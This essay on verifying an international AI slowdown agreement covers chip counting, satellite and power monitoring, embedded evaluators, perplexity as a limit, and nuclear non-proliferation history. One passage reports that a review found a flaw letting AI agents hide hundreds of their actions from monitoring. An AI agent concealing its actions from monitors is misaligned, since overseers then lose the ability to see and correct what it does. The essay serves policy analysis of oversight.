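An inspector has several ways to find the largest project. Few factories make the chips, so sales records show who has bought tens of thousands of them. The building and its cooling equipment appear on satellite images, and it draws 40 megawatts, roughly what 30,000 American homes use. The middle project would fit in part of an ordinary office building, and the smallest uses about as much power as an electric cooker.

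So inspectors lose track of a capability as the limit on it weakens. The draft agreement's rule for anyone with more than 16 H100s is meant to address this. Sixteen chips would take about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but less than three weeks to complete one of 10²². The rule works better for future chips than for those already sold, because some of those have been smuggled and nobody has a complete list of their owners.

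Satellites and electricity meters can't show what a data centre's chips are doing. A data centre that trains a model looks much like one that answers customers' questions, and a company could train a model across several sites. During the pauses of 2026, outsiders could not have confirmed from power use that OpenAI or Anthropic had stopped anything. Satellites and meters also can't detect a stolen copy of a model's weights, a new training method in a researcher's notes, or a small amount of further training on a published model.

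Embedded evaluators can see some of this. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But the evaluators depend on the company's records, which may have gaps. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

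Developers also lack a common measure of what they are limiting. OpenAI proposes perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next word of a text:

Perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each word that actually came next. If the model always assigned the next word a probability of 10%, its perplexity would be 10. A lower perplexity is better. OpenAI published figures for its own models, even though competitors could learn from them.

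Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports several problems with using perplexity as a limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that it is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the improvement from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI calculates the figures from its own internal code, so nobody else can check them. Its proposal also lacks a first threshold, anyone to verify it and a penalty for crossing it. Amodei's proposal provides for outside testing, but so far only for companies under American law.

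### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments have tried twice to agree on who may have nuclear weapons. The first attempt, made when only one country had the bomb, failed. The second came after five countries had it.

In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage everything dangerous, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material, and would license harmless uses. It could inspect any country. No member of the Security Council could veto punishing a country that broke the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system was working.

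The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, then settle inspection later. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan had no chance of adoption because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

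Each side asked the other to take the risk first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its project while the United States still had bombs. The United States, under Gromyko's plan, would have given up its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any. Better inspectors would have reduced the American risk but not the Soviet one.

Amodei's approach to China has some of the same difficulty. He wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" while they slow down, and to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments where feasible. China would be negotiating with a country that was trying to restrict its access to chips and keep it behind. A larger lead gives the United States more time, but it also gives China less reason to sign an agreement that would preserve that lead. The AI Futures Project's plan deals with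 this by letting other countries catch up.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In exchange, they gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

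President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty isn't the only reason the number stayed low, because countries such as West Germany and Japan also had American protection and would have risked losing it if they had built their own weapons. But almost every country has joined the treaty, even though its rules openly favour the first five countries to test nuclear weapons.

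But the exchange also helped India carry out its first nuclear test, in 1974. India made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplying countries responded by restricting their nuclear exports.

A similar exchange for AI might give countries cheap access to frontier models, help in defending against cyberattacks, or a share of the chips in return for staying under a limit. Kumari (2026) warns in *AI slow down* that countries outside the American-Chinese contest could lose influence over the rules if the two powers see AI mainly as a race. Those countries have little reason to enforce a limit that only preserves other countries' position. Many will never train a frontier model, so access to one might be worth more to them than the right to build one.

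The comparison with nuclear material breaks down in several places:

- **The amount needed:** The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors have been able to work with nearly the same quantities for decades. The compute needed for a given AI capability may fall by two thirds or more every year.
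- **Copying:** If someone diverts plutonium, the stock is smaller than the records say it should be. If someone copies a model's weights, nothing is missing.
- **Peaceful uses:** Most power reactors run on uranium that is not enriched enough for a bomb. A model that writes software for a bank can also help to build its successor, so a country that receives the civilian technology receives much of what the agreement is meant to control.
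- **Who has to agree:** Governments ran the early bomb projects. Private companies run the leading AI projects, and they lose customers while they wait.

Chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium, because inspectors can count them. They also become outdated within a few years, so a government that controls new supplies gains influence over time. But as methods improve, a country can do more each year with the chips it already has, whereas it can't make many more bombs from the same stock of plutonium.

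### What an agreement would need

American developers' closest rivals during a short delay are one another, so they need a rule that binds them all before they need one that binds China. If every American company delayed by the same amount, none would lose ground to the others. But once the total delay approaches the American lead over China, about seven months on the more cautious estimate, this works only if China is also slowing down or can't use the delay to catch up.

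China is more likely to slow down if neither side has to give up its advantage first. The two governments could slow down in stages, each making a small reduction and then another after a period of inspection. If one country caught the other cheating, it would have lost little by then. Inspectors would have to report within weeks any change in what a developer is training, so that the others have time to respond.

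Somebody also needs the authority to lower a compute limit as methods improve, without negotiating a new treaty each time. Newcomers would have to receive enough in return to accept the lower limit. A company that can rent a very good model may not need to train its own, but a government that fears being cut off will want to train one anyway. Access would therefore have to be guaranteed even during political disputes, which would be hard for an American company to promise because it is subject to American export law.

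An agreement can survive even if some countries refuse to join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived with four nuclear-armed countries outside it, because one more arsenal did not make restraint pointless for everyone else. An AI agreement's survival would depend on whether the members' own models could defend them against what the refuser built. If Yudkowsky is right that they could not, the members would have to prevent even the first violation, including one by a small project that satellites cannot detect.
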